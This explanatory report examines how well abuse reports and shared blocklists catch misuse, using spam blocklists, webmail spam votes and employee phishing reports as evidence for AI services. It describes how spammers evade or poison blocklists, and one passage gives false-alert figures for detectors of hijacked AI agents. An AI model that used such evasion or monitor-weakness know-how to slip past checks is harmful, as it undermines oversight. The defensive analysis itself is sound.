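# How well user abuse reports and shared blocklists detect misuse of AI services

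## What abuse reports and blocklists are, and how their performance is measured

An abuse report is a message telling an online service that someone is abusing it. It may come from a user, a victim or an outside body such as a child-protection hotline. A blocklist (called a "blacklist" in older sources) is a list of addresses, websites or accounts that its maintainer judges abusive, and that others use to block or inspect them. Email providers, browser makers and security companies have relied on both for decades. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012), a guide for people who run such lists, dates the first public list of spam senders to 1997 and counts more than 700 public lists by 2012.

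AI operators, the companies that run AI models and sell access to them, have faced the same kind of problem more recently. Some of their customers engage in misuse, which is any use that breaks the operator's rules, such as fraud, hacking or unauthorised copying of the model. Operators ban these customers and have begun to share information about them. Judging whether this will work better than the older tools did depends partly on how performance is measured.

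### How a report or a listing leads to a block

Someone who sees harm reports it to a service through a button, a form or an email address. Staff or software then check the claim against the service's rules and records. If they confirm it, the service removes the content, suspends the account or takes the site offline, and the accused party may appeal. The process can miss abuse at any stage. Many victims never report it, some report it to the wrong company, and a service may ignore a correct report.

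Services mostly publish figures about the later steps. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com and Tumblr, publishes the number of illegal-content notices it received, the number that led to action and the median response time. Expert reporters can have high success rates. According to Better Internet for Kids, the French hotline Point de Contact sent platforms 29,640 notifications in 2025, and the platforms removed 28,800 pieces of content, or 97%. This suggests the hotline was usually right, although platforms may also remove content just to be safe.

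It is harder to show that a report caused the removal. In *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of domain names that criminals register, researchers complained about 768 phishing domains (sites that imitate a trusted one to steal passwords) to 22 companies that sell domain names. The reported domains stayed up for 70 minutes on average and the unreported ones for 61. The researchers suspect that the sellers already subscribed to data on abusive domains, or that other people were complaining at the same time. In *ReDence* (2026), researchers reported 4,042 scam sites to four protection services and to the sites' hosting companies. Within seven days, the share that Google Safe Browsing flagged rose from 16.3% to 33.0%. That rise could have other causes, so they also counted acknowledgements from hosting companies, 26 of which confirmed that the reports had contributed to the removal of 583 sites.

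Evidence for a spam blocklist often comes from a spam trap, an email address that nobody uses, so any mail sent there is suspect. If the evidence meets the list's criteria, the maintainer adds the sender's IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet) or domain name. Maintainers usually distribute the list through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into addresses, though large users may copy the whole list instead. When a message arrives, the receiving mail server looks up the sender and can either refuse the message or treat the listing as one factor in a score. *Survey and Analysis of DNS Filtering Components* (Magnusson, 2024) describes a similar arrangement for web traffic, in which the server that looks up names for a network compares each request with a list and blocks or redirects the matches.

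Lewis and Sergeant recommend that blocklist entries expire unless the reason for them persists, and that maintainers answer removal requests within two days and never later than seven. They hold the users of a list responsible for blocking, since a list blocks nothing unless someone uses it. They also accept that some lists include entire ranges of addresses because a few addresses in the range sent spam, which affects innocent senders. This is one cause of wrongful listing, in which an innocent party is listed, often because it shares an address or credential with an abuser.

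### Precision, coverage, latency and gaming

Three quantities describe how well a list performs:

- precision = abusive items on the list ÷ all items on the list
- coverage = abusive items on the list ÷ all abusive items
- latency = time of listing − time at which the abuse began

A list of 100 addresses, 90 of which belong to spammers, has a precision of 90%. If there are 9,000 spammers in the world, its coverage is 1%. Maintainers can usually trade precision for coverage or the reverse, since stricter criteria keep out innocent parties but also let more abusers through. The same formulas work for reports if "on the list" is replaced with "reported", and latency can also be measured up to the moment of blocking.

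Studies vary more than these formulas suggest, especially in when they start measuring delay. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) defines a "reaction time" that starts when someone observes the malicious party. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues), which compares commercial and public lists, mostly measures how long an entry takes to reach one list after appearing on any other. Both delays are easier to measure than the one that matters to victims, and both leave out the time when the abuser was active but unnoticed.

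Gaming is deliberate action to distort precision, coverage or latency. A false report, made to harm an innocent party or shield an abuser, lowers precision if the service believes it. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes continued exploitation of the US copyright procedure for taking material down after a notice, and says that bad actors increasingly use AI for such purposes. Magnusson explains that malicious software can reduce coverage by computing new domain names from the current date, which makes a list of yesterday's names of little use. Abusers can also exploit a list's own rules. Lewis and Sergeant warn that people may "game" an expiry policy that is too explicit, because a spammer who knows when an entry expires can wait until then and start again, and the list's operators have to catch up from the beginning.

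### Why a good list can be mostly wrong

Precision depends heavily on how common abuse is. A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its blocklist contains 60% of the abusive accounts and, by mistake, 0.5% of the others. The list therefore contains 600 abusive accounts and 4,995 others, so its precision is about 11%.

| Invented example | 1,000 abusive accounts | 10,000 abusive accounts |
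|---|---|---|
| Correct listings (60% of abusive accounts) | 600 | 6,000 |
| Wrong listings (0.5% of the rest) | 4,995 | 4,950 |
| All listings | 5,595 | 10,950 |
| Precision | about 11% | about 55% |

In the first column nearly nine out of ten listed accounts are innocent. In the second, abuse is ten times as common, and more than half of the listings are correct, though the list has become no better at telling abusers from others. In general, if *b* is the share of accounts that are abusive (the base rate), *c* the coverage and *w* the share of innocent accounts wrongly listed, then

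precision = *bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*).

Better coverage hardly helps in the first column. A list that included all 1,000 abusers at the same error rate would have a precision of only 17%. To reach 50% with the original coverage, the service would have to cut wrong listings to 600, or 0.06% of innocent accounts.

Neglecting this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies it to software that raises an alarm when someone breaks into a computer system. Axelsson assumed a small installation that produces a million log records a day, twenty of which come from intrusions. If a detector flags all twenty and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real. At that rate, Axelsson expected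 the person on duty to have stopped looking at them.

The same arithmetic applies to tools that monitor AI systems. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers software meant to notice when an attacker has taken over an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. When 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, one detector produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. A service with many security professionals among its customers, whose legitimate work can resemble an attack, should therefore expect lower precision than one without, even if both have the same proportion of abusers.

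A service can seldom measure precision directly, but it can set limits on it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. If each reversal corrected a mistake made in those six months, at least about 0.4% of the bans were wrong. The real share may be much higher, since many people who lose an account never appeal. Not all these bans concern fraud or hacking. An Anthropic help page also lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban.

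Li and colleagues set a limit of this kind for blocklists by looking for entries that clearly did not belong. Of 47 lists of IP addresses, 33 contained at least one address that no traffic could have reached at the time, and 21 contained addresses belonging to very popular websites, including GitHub and Dropbox.

### Estimating coverage without a full count

Coverage is harder to measure because its denominator is the total number of abusive items, and nobody has a complete register of spammers, scam sites or fraudulent accounts. Abusers who evade detection are missing from the records, so researchers use substitutes for the total.

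One way to judge how complete blocklists are is to compare them with each other. If two lists claim to cover the same threat but share few entries, neither can be close to complete, provided that the entries are mostly correct. Li and colleagues found that 73% of all entries on lists of addresses that scan the internet for weak points appeared on only one list. For lists of malware servers and of spam senders, the figure was above 97%. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) matched free blocklists against the names that real users looked up in June 2025, and two of the lists had no matches in common. Overlaps also give a rough idea of latency. *A different cup of TI?* compared two paid services and found that, for the few entries they shared, one company listed the entry a month after the other on average.

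Such comparisons cannot measure the abuse that every list missed, so researchers also need a separate record of attacks. Li and colleagues used a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Nobody has a good reason to contact these addresses, so a machine that contacts many of them in quick succession is almost certainly scanning. Over three months in 2018, the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanners, and all the scan lists together contained 1.7% of them. For scanners that had contacted more than 10,000 addresses in a day, coverage was around 10%. Most lists had a median delay of one to three days after the telescope first recorded the same address.

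Deri and Fusco (2023), in *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness*, got a much higher coverage figure with a smaller record of attacks. They monitored traffic at an Italian service provider and a northern European university, and counted as scanners only machines that contacted at least 128 unused addresses in a day. In the same week, the best list contained 50.5% of the scanners that reached the provider but 14.6% of those that reached the university. Coverage depends on the record of attacks used to measure it, so it makes little sense to quote a coverage figure without identifying that record.

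Their results also show that low overlap between lists does not guarantee a large gain from combining them. The lists had few entries in common, but adding two more to the best one raised coverage at the provider only from 50.5% to 50.9%, because hardly any of the extra entries were machines that scanned this network. The lists did better on precision, since none of the addresses whose traffic showed at most minor problems appeared on any of them. Deri and Fusco conclude that maintainers tune their lists for precision and accept the loss of coverage. Malware lists may be no more complete. Pendleton and colleagues cite a study in which 15 of them together contained 20% of the domains that some major malware families used.

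The remaining substitute is to plant test cases. For instance, researchers can put up harmless imitations of phishing sites, report them and time how long browsers take to show a warning. They then know every case and exactly when it started, but artificial cases may not resemble what criminals do.

### The parts of an AI service

People usually use an AI model through an app, after opening an account with an email address and perhaps a payment card. A company that wants to build a model into its own product uses an API, a channel through which one program sends requests to another. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying customer. The operator therefore knows which account to bill but may not know who is sending the requests. The key may be stolen, or the account may belong to a reseller, such as a proxy service that passes many customers' requests to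 the operator through accounts it controls.

The three measures depend on what counts as one item. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reseller serves 500 customers through one account and five of them run scams. Banning the account is correct if we count accounts, but the ban's precision is 1% if we count customers. Pendleton and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about intrusion detectors, whose results depend on whether one counts single packets of data or whole exchanges between two machines.

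Operators of AI services have more information than the maintainer of a spam list. They process the text of each request and answer, and they typically hold account records such as email and IP addresses, payment details and times of use. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers, which are versions of its own model Claude, that check for particular kinds of violation during a conversation. The company also compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material, takes reports from users and acts against whole accounts. User reports probably play a smaller part here than in email, because the victim of a scam message can report the sender's address but has hardly any way to find out whether a model wrote the message or which company ran the model.

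The distinction between the text and the other records matters when information leaves the company. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, for example, lists 620 government requests for non-content data and 146 for content in the first half of 2026. Companies often share data with each other as indicators, which are single details that can match across companies, such as an IP address, domain, email address or payment card. An operator that receives only an indicator does not have the conversation that made the first company suspicious, so it has less evidence for judging its own customer.

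## Blocklists of addresses that send spam

An email blocklist gives a mail server only the maintainer's opinion of the IP address that is trying to deliver a message. The server often has to accept or refuse the message on that basis before the text arrives. In the 2000s, the better lists caught nearly two thirds of spam while blocking little legitimate mail. Most of their failures, then and since, come from the fact that an IP address doesn't reliably identify who is using it.

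### Looking up an address

Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, two software engineers, began their list in 1997 as a record of addresses that had sent them spam or annoyed them in other ways. According to Levine (2010), *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, they first distributed it as a feed for routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks, which then blocked all traffic from those addresses. Many network managers wanted to refuse the spam but were not prepared to take a router feed, so Rand and Vixie put the list into the Domain Name System (DNS), and other maintainers copied the method.

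Suppose that a machine at 192.0.2.10 connects to a mail server, and that the server uses a list with the invented domain bad.example.com. The server reverses the four numbers of the address, adds the list's domain and asks the DNS for the result:

```
Query:                        10.2.0.192.bad.example.com
Reply if it is on the list:   127.0.0.2
Reply if it is not:           no such name
```

The lookup reverses the numbers in an IP address because a DNS name puts its most general part last, whereas an IP address puts it first. This order lets a single entry cover every address that begins with 192.0.2. The reply is a code in the form of an IP address, and a maintainer can use different codes for different reasons for listing. Spamhaus, whose lists are the most widely used, returns 127.0.0.2 for a source of spam and 127.0.0.4 for a machine infected with malware. Levine recommends that maintainers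 also publish a short text giving the reason, which the mail server can pass on to the sender when it refuses a message.

A server that refuses mail based on these replies depends heavily on the list's maintainer. Levine reports that some maintainers closed their lists by listing every address on the internet, which caused anyone still using the lists to refuse all mail. For this reason, a working list always includes the test address 127.0.0.2 and never includes 127.0.0.1, so that servers can check both from time to time. Servers can also misread the replies. Spamhaus returns error codes to heavy users of its free service, and its *Your email has bounced back from the recipient* warns that a server that does not recognise these codes may treat every sender as listed, or none.

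### How an address gets onto a list and off it

*HADES Attack* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined how 29 blocklist maintainers work. Their most important source of evidence is spam traps, which are email addresses that never had a user or no longer have one. A few maintainers also identify spammers in the mail they filter for customers, while others receive mail logs from partner organisations or complaints from mail users.

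Some messages sent to traps are ordinary mail with a mistyped address, because some of Spamhaus's trap domains are misspellings of popular mail domains. Customers of Coremail, a large Chinese email provider, tried to send 187,990 messages to Spamhaus traps over 15 months. These were a small portion of Coremail's mail, but they damaged the reputation of servers that its other customers also used.

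Most lists remove an address automatically after a period without new evidence. When Li, Lu and colleagues got their own test servers listed, SpamCop removed them within three days, and most of the other lists took seven to 30 days. Many maintainers allow earlier removal if the owner proves control of the address and explains what happened, though they tend to be stricter with repeat offenders. Three charge a fee of up to $500. Another accepts a request only if it comes from the listed address itself, so a business that rents space on a shared mail server cannot apply. These rules are meant to stop spammers from getting their addresses removed, but they burden an innocent sender more than a spammer who can simply move to another machine.

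### How much spam the lists caught

Ramachandran and Feamster (2006), in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, registered a domain with no real mailboxes, so that all mail arriving there was spam. They collected more than 10 million messages between August 2004 and January 2006. Their server checked each sender's address against eight blocklists as the message arrived. About 80% of the spam came from addresses on at least one list, and more than half came from addresses on two or more. SpamCop, the list that covered the most spam, covered only about half of it.

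Jung and colleagues had earlier found 80% of spam-sending addresses on blocklists, but they checked two months after recording the traffic, too late for a listing to help the people who had received the spam. Ramachandran and Feamster's result is therefore more useful, though it probably overstates how well the lists work, because their empty domain was in effect a spam trap and maintainers gather much of their evidence with traps.

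Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian (2008), in *Shades of Grey*, monitored the mail entering and leaving an academic network of more than 7,000 machines for about ten days in June 2008. They used the filtering program SpamAssassin to sort 1,074,508 delivered messages into spam and legitimate mail, then compared the results with four blocklists. In an earlier test on mailboxes sorted by hand, SpamAssassin wrongly flagged about 0.5% of legitimate messages and missed about 5% of spam.

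| List | Spam messages missed | Legitimate messages flagged | Addresses sending legitimate mail that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 98.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| SORBS | 64.8% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| SpamCop | 34.9% | 2.3% | 13.6% |
| Spamhaus | 36.3% | 0.6% | 5.2% |

The last two columns differ so much because ten machines sent 80% of the legitimate mail. A list that omits those ten makes few mistakes per message even if it wrongly flags many small senders, which can be a heavy burden on people who run their own mail servers.

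About 80% of the mail was spam, and this high base rate raised precision. At the error rates in the table, roughly 94% of the messages that SORBS flagged were spam. If only 20% of the mail had been spam, the figure would have been about 48% for SORBS but still about 96% for Spamhaus.

SpamAssassin may be an unreliable check on the blocklists, since it can count a blocklist entry as evidence of spam. If it did so here, the lists look more accurate than they were. The results also depend on the score at which SpamAssassin classifies a message as spam, which is 5.0 points. When Sinha and colleagues raised this threshold to 5.5, the share of legitimate mail that Spamhaus appeared to flag rose from 0.6% to 4.0%.

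SORBS, SpamCop and Spamhaus together missed 21% of the spam, close to the 20% that Ramachandran and Feamster had found using a different kind of data and eight lists, including these three. The three lists often flagged the same spam but rarely the same legitimate mail, which suggests that a server could refuse less legitimate mail by requiring a sender to be on two lists. Based on the overlaps that Sinha and colleagues published, this rule would have caught about 64% of the spam, as much as Spamhaus caught alone and 15 percentage points less than refusing every sender on any of the three.

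### How things stand now

Few mail operators seem to follow such a rule. Li, Lu and colleagues searched 190 million bounce messages (notices of failed delivery) that Coremail received between June 2022 and September 2023. They found 307,244 receiving domains whose bounce messages gave a blocklist as the reason for refusing mail. More than 90% of these domains used Spamhaus, and about 95% appeared to rely on only one list. Among the 100 domains that received the most mail, 53 used a blocklist. The true counts are higher, because some servers refuse mail without naming the list. In a separate test, seven of 15 popular email providers rejected more than 99% of messages from an address on the Spamhaus list.

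Evidence that operators trust the lists does not show that the lists catch as much spam as they did in 2008. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) suggests that they catch less when spammers try to evade them. It covers spam sent through residential proxies, networks that relay traffic through ordinary household connections. Mail servers rejected 76% of this spam. Blocklists accounted for about 30% of the rejections and text filters for 69%, so blocklists stopped roughly 23% of the messages and text filters 53%. The senders had chosen a method that evades address lists, so this is not a fair sample of all spam, but it shows why providers no longer depend on addresses alone.

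Lists of other kinds of attackers also miss many addresses. Deri and Fusco, who also counted scanners, watched one mail server and one web server for a day, looking for failed logins and similar attacks. The lists contained 42% of the mail server's 450 attackers and 73% of the web server's 75. Scanners tend to keep their addresses for a while, and a four-day-old copy of the list that worked best against them caught only 1.4 percentage points fewer than a fresh copy. Spam senders can stop using an address within minutes, so the same delay would make a spam list much less effective.

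### Wrongful listing through shared and reassigned addresses

Several people can share an IP address, because many homes, offices and mobile networks use network address translation (NAT), which lets a group of devices use one public address. Many internet providers also assign addresses temporarily, so a customer can receive an address that is still blocklisted because a previous customer sent spam from it.

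Blocklisting can affect much more than email. One user had to prove they were human on every website protected by Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for other sites, because someone else sharing their address had been sending spam. *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), published by APNIC, the body that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, notes that Cloudflare advised such users to get a new address, which may be expensive or impossible.

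Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, tried to measure how often blocklisted addresses are shared by several users or reassigned from one user to another. They followed 151 public blocklists for 83 days in 2019 and 2020, during which 2.2 million addresses appeared on them. To find shared addresses, they contacted users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and looked for two or more answering from the same address at the same time. To find reassigned addresses, they used 16 months of logs from small measuring devices that volunteers keep at home. If a device's address changed about once a day, they treated the surrounding block of 256 addresses as temporary.

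About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address, and about 53% contained at least one temporary address. Of all listed addresses, 29,700 were shared and 22,700 were temporary, each a little over 1% of the total. The true number of shared addresses must be higher, because the method detects only addresses with several active BitTorrent users, and such users turned up in only 30% of the networks that had listed addresses. The count of temporary addresses could be too high or too low within a block, and the study missed most of the world because the volunteers' devices were mostly in Europe and North America.

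The researchers detected two active users behind 68.5% of the shared addresses and fewer than ten behind 97.8%, but one address had 78. These are minimums because they leave out anyone who was not using BitTorrent at the time. An office or a mobile network may have many more people behind one address than the researchers counted.

Listings lasted ten days on average for shared addresses, three for temporary ones and nine for all listed addresses. Some reused addresses stayed on a list for 44 days, the full length of the longer monitoring period, so they may have been listed for much longer. If an address changes hands every day, even a three-day listing blocks the spammer only on the first day and then blocks two other customers, while the spammer moves to an unlisted address. The listing therefore loses both precision and coverage.

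Ramanathan and colleagues surveyed 65 network operators, of whom 85% used blocklists and 59% used them to block traffic directly. Among the 34 who answered questions about reused addresses, 76% thought that reassigning addresses made blocklists inaccurate, and 56% thought the same of large-scale address sharing. The researchers propose that spam filters treat reused addresses less harshly, for example by greylisting, in which a server temporarily refuses mail from an unfamiliar sender and accepts it if the sender tries again. They would still block reused addresses during an attack that floods a network with traffic, because stopping the attack then matters more than avoiding a few wrongful blocks.

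Shared mail servers create a similar problem because the address belongs to an email provider and not to its users. Sinha and colleagues found six Google mail servers on the SORBS list that had sent a significant amount of legitimate mail to their network. They tested how three providers handled mail written on a website. Yahoo and AOL added the writer's IP address to the message, so a blocklist could target that person. Gmail did not, so a maintainer could stop a Gmail spammer only by listing the server, which affected everyone who used it. The researchers were not sure that this explained the listings. An AI operator is in much the same position with a reseller's account, since it may be able to block only the whole account and not the customer responsible.

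### How spammers evade the lists, and how others can misuse them

The simplest way to evade a blocklist is to use each machine only briefly. Ramachandran and Feamster found that 4,693 computers infected with a malicious program called Bobax had sent spam to their domain. About three quarters of them were active only once, for less than two minutes, and most sent fewer than 100 messages in 18 months. Sinha and colleagues found the same pattern among the 67,442 senders that every list had missed. Only 100 of these sent 20 or more spam messages to the network they studied, and at least 80% appeared there for just one second.

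Machines that send spam only briefly are difficult to catch even with a very fast list. In the tests by Li, Lu and colleagues, an address that wrote to a trap appeared on the Spamhaus list after three minutes, which is too late to block a machine that stops after two. Other lists took up to a day. Mail servers may also store lookup results, which adds to the delay. The listing can still protect other networks if the machine later sends spam to them, and this is the strongest reason to share lists. About 85% of the addresses that spammed Ramachandran and Feamster's domain sent it fewer than ten messages, so only someone who combined reports from many domains could see the larger campaign.

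Some spammers temporarily took over entire ranges of addresses by announcing to the internet's routers that the ranges belonged to them. They withdrew the announcement after sending their spam. Half of the addresses that Ramachandran and Feamster saw in such cases were not on any blocklist. Residential proxies now offer an easier way to avoid blocklists, since a spammer can switch quickly to another household and another internet provider.

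Given these patterns, maintainers could catch more spam by listing ranges instead of single addresses. This would block future spammers in those ranges, but also their honest neighbours. Ramachandran and Feamster found that 20 networks sent 36% of the spam, but several of those networks were large internet providers with many honest customers.

Spammers can also query a public blocklist, just as mail servers do, to find out which of their machines it contains and then send from the others. Li, Lu and colleagues tracked their own test servers this way and could see when each one was listed and removed. Levine notes that maintainers can estimate from their query logs how much mail an address sends, because receiving servers look it up for each message. In principle, a maintainer could also notice queries about machines that are not yet sending mail and treat them as a warning.

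Attackers can also use blocklists, like false reports, against innocent senders. Li, Lu and colleagues sent mail from their own harmless servers to the addresses that blocklist maintainers use to catch spammers. Fourteen maintainers listed the servers, taking between three minutes and 24 hours. An attacker who could make someone else's server send such mail could get the victim's email blocked for a week or more.

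The researchers monitored 50,987 outgoing mail servers of popular email providers and websites for two months and found 77% of them on at least one blocklist and 17% on the Spamhaus list. Many of these listings may have been correct in the sense that the servers did send spam, since large providers also have spammers among their customers, but they show that maintainers do not reliably keep shared servers off their lists. Five of the 14 maintainers acknowledged this weakness. SpamCop and Mailspike confirmed it but said that defences would be difficult to afford.

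### From addresses to domains

Email providers have increasingly attached reputation to the sender's domain, such as example.org, because a domain can stay the same when its owner changes servers. For a long time this was impractical, because anyone could write any domain into a message. Three technical standards address this:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish in the DNS which IP addresses may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the connecting address is among them.
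- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature to each message. The receiver verifies it with a public key that the domain's owner has put in the DNS.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that a domain verified by either method matches the one in the "From" line that the reader sees. The owner can also publish what receivers should do with mail that fails.

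With these checks, two companies that share a mail server can have separate reputations, and a spammer cannot easily exploit another sender's good reputation. The Spamhaus Domain Blocklist is a shared list of domains, whose reputations Spamhaus calculates from many factors, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Looking up a domain is simpler than looking up an address, because the server puts the domain in front of the list's name without reversing it.

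*Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records at 56.5% of 12 million popular domains from early 2023. Some records are too broad to prove much. Gmail's covers more than 300,000 addresses, according to Li, Lu and colleagues. If a record permits a range that several organisations share, other users of that range may be able to pass the check. Strict enforcement also causes errors. Hager and Petrlic reported in 2026 that major providers rejected some messages that complied with every policy, and traced the failures to DNS records that were too large or that the receiving software handled badly.

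Authentication protects innocent domains only if blocklist maintainers check the results. In the 2025 tests, three maintainers, including Spamhaus, listed domains that the researchers had forged as the senders of their messages, even though the SPF and DKIM checks would have failed. Wrongly listing a domain can do more harm than wrongly listing an address. Four registries, the companies that manage endings such as .xyz and .store, suspend domains that appear on a blocklist, so a false listing could take down the victim's website as well as its email.

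A spammer can also own a verified domain. They can register one, set up all three standards correctly and send spam until the domain gets a bad reputation. Li, Lu and colleagues followed 219,961 newly registered domains in June 2024 and found 7,019 (3.2%) on blocklists within a month. Spamhaus sells a separate list of "zero reputation" domains, which lets mail servers be wary of new domains before anyone has misused them. This makes honest new businesses wait to be trusted, and it doesn't stop spammers who are willing to wait.

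A stable identity therefore needs to be hard to replace as well as hard to forge. An API key is hard to forge, but a thief who steals one also gets its owner's reputation. A banned customer who can open another account with a new email address loses about as little as a spammer who has to buy a new domain.

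## Reports by mail users, employees and scam victims

Blocklist maintainers get much of their evidence from spam traps, which no one reads. A person who receives an abusive message can judge its content and report it, even if the sending address isn't on a blocklist. These reports work well when many people receive the same message and someone checks them, but badly when a service publishes every report unchecked. Abusers have also learned to submit their own reports and votes.

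### Webmail users and the "report spam" button

Gmail users can mark any message as spam, and Google combines their reports into a daily rate for each sender. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, a guide for organisations that send a lot of mail, defines it roughly as follows:

spam rate = inbox messages that recipients mark as spam ÷ messages delivered to the inboxes of "engaged" recipients

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A domain that does this once remains a bulk sender permanently. Bulk senders should keep their spam complaint rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. If 5,000 messages all reach engaged recipients' inboxes, five complaints bring the rate to 0.1% and 15 bring it to 0.3%. If Gmail puts 4,000 of them in spam folders, three complaints about the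 other 1,000 bring it to 0.3%.

Delivery already suffers when recipients report more than 0.1% of a sender's messages as spam, and it gets worse as the rate rises. A bulk sender above 0.3% also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row. Such low limits make sense if most people delete or ignore unwanted mail without reporting it. If only one recipient in 50 reports it, a rate of 0.3% means that 15% of the messages were unwanted.

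A spammer can have a low complaint rate. When Gmail moves most of a spammer's messages to spam folders, few reach inboxes, where people can report them, so the rate can suddenly drop to zero. Google therefore also rates the reputation of domains and IP addresses, counting both the messages its filters catch and those users report.

A complaint also does not always mean that the sender broke a rule. Some people report a newsletter they signed up for because they no longer want it. When researchers ask people to sort mail into spam and legitimate messages, the participants get roughly 3% to 7% wrong, and errors are probably more frequent in everyday use. Google requires marketing messages from bulk senders to include a one-click way to unsubscribe, and warns that recipients are more likely to report messages without one. Spam reports mostly measure whether people want a message, which makes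 them useful for sorting mail but weaker as evidence of fraud.

Some mail providers also report complaints back to senders through a feedback loop. In Gmail's version, the sender adds an identifier to each message in a campaign, and Google shows the spam rate for each identifier once there are enough complaints. A company that sends mail for many clients can give each client a separate identifier to find out whose mail draws complaints. A spammer could use the same figures to learn which wording draws the fewest.

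### Votes that shield spammers

Webmail users can also move a message out of the spam folder by marking it "not spam", and spammers have exploited this. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examined four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers were using automated programs to make large numbers of hijacked accounts vote "not spam" on incoming spam. These votes caused the provider's filters to treat the messages as legitimate, so the spammers' IP addresses could keep sending for longer.

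The attack needed few new resources because spammers already had machines that could log in and vote. *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (Ramachandran, 2011) estimates that botnets, or networks of hijacked computers, sent over 90% of spam.

Ramachandran and colleagues explain that existing detection methods missed the attack because a single false vote looks much like an honest mistake. They used clustering, which groups accounts by similar behaviour, and flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised. Their method was nearly ten times as effective as the clustering methods that providers used to find hijacked accounts sending spam.

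The reported false positive rate was 0.17%. If that is a share of all honest accounts, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000 of them. Closing those accounts would be a serious problem, but only ignoring their votes would be much less serious because most of the owners would never notice.

Google's formula has a related weakness. Messages that users move out of the spam folder count as delivered to the inbox, which increases the denominator and lowers the complaint rate. For example, a spammer who gets 20 complaints about 5,000 inbox messages has a rate of 0.4%. If 3,000 accounts under the spammer's control each move one message out of the spam folder, the rate falls to 0.25%. Counting only engaged recipients may prevent this if Google can tell hijacked accounts from active users.

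### Employees with a report button

Employees who report suspicious mail have an advantage over ordinary webmail users, because they often know what their employer would send. Someone who gets a message about moving to a new email system can ask a colleague whether the company is moving to one.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) studied employees' reports of suspicious email at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees, in random order and at random times. It also gave them and about 6,300 others a button in their email program for reporting suspicious messages. A commercial security product examined each reported email more thoroughly than the company's ordinary filter, for instance by following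 its links. IT staff could confirm or overturn the product's verdict.

The participants reported 11,035 of the 117,864 simulated emails (9.4%) and clicked on 6,680 (5.7%). Office workers who used computers every day reported 22% of the emails they received. Staff who mostly used one specialised program, such as the sales software in a shop, reported 7.6%.

These rates may be too high for real phishing. To test warnings, the company had put a notice above the simulated emails sent to two thirds of participants, saying the message looked suspicious. It did not add these notices to real mail that its filter flagged as suspicious, so some employees may have learned that a notice meant an exercise.

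#### Accuracy and workload

Lain and colleagues put the accuracy of reports at 68%, or 79% if reports of ordinary spam count as correct. These figures appear to include reports of simulated phishing emails. Employees also reported 7,191 real emails, of which 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. Only the remaining 1,289, about 18%, were worse than spam. A company that sends no simulated emails should expect an accuracy closer to 18% than to 68%.

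The low precision created little extra work for the company. The security product settled all but 689 of the 7,191 cases on its own, which left the IT staff about 1.5 emails a day, and they overturned its verdict only 50 times. The researchers therefore advise companies to encourage employees to report whenever they are in doubt. This advice depends on having a fairly reliable second check that takes little work.

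Correct reports also helped the company find many other dangerous emails. In the last five months, employees sent in 918 reports of real phishing emails. By searching for similar messages from around the same dates, the company found 252 campaigns totaling 28,830 emails, and another 1,534 emails with malware attached. That is about 33 dangerous emails per report, although some must have arrived before anyone reported the campaign, too early for a report to block them.

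#### Speed and fatigue

About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues apply these figures to a hypothetical campaign that reaches 100 employees. They expect eight to 25 reports and, "with high probability", at least one in the first five minutes.

That is somewhat optimistic. If each report has a 10% chance of arriving within five minutes, independently of the others, the chance of at least one early report is 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with eight. The company also sent its simulated emails at random times, so the experiment did not directly measure how fast employees react to a campaign that reaches everyone at once. Still, even a half-hour delay is short compared with that of lists of scanning machines, which typically lagged one to three days behind a network telescope.

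Employees didn't tire of reporting during the 15 months, and the share of simulated emails they reported stayed roughly constant. But only 29% of participants ever reported anything, and 90% of those who did reported six emails or fewer. Reporting continued because the company had many employees, each of whom had to report only occasionally.

Employees who learned that they had correctly reported a malicious email later reported more than others did. This difference probably overstates the effect of the feedback, because the comparison group included people who had been eligible for praise but had reported only legitimate mail. They may have been less skilled or less interested.

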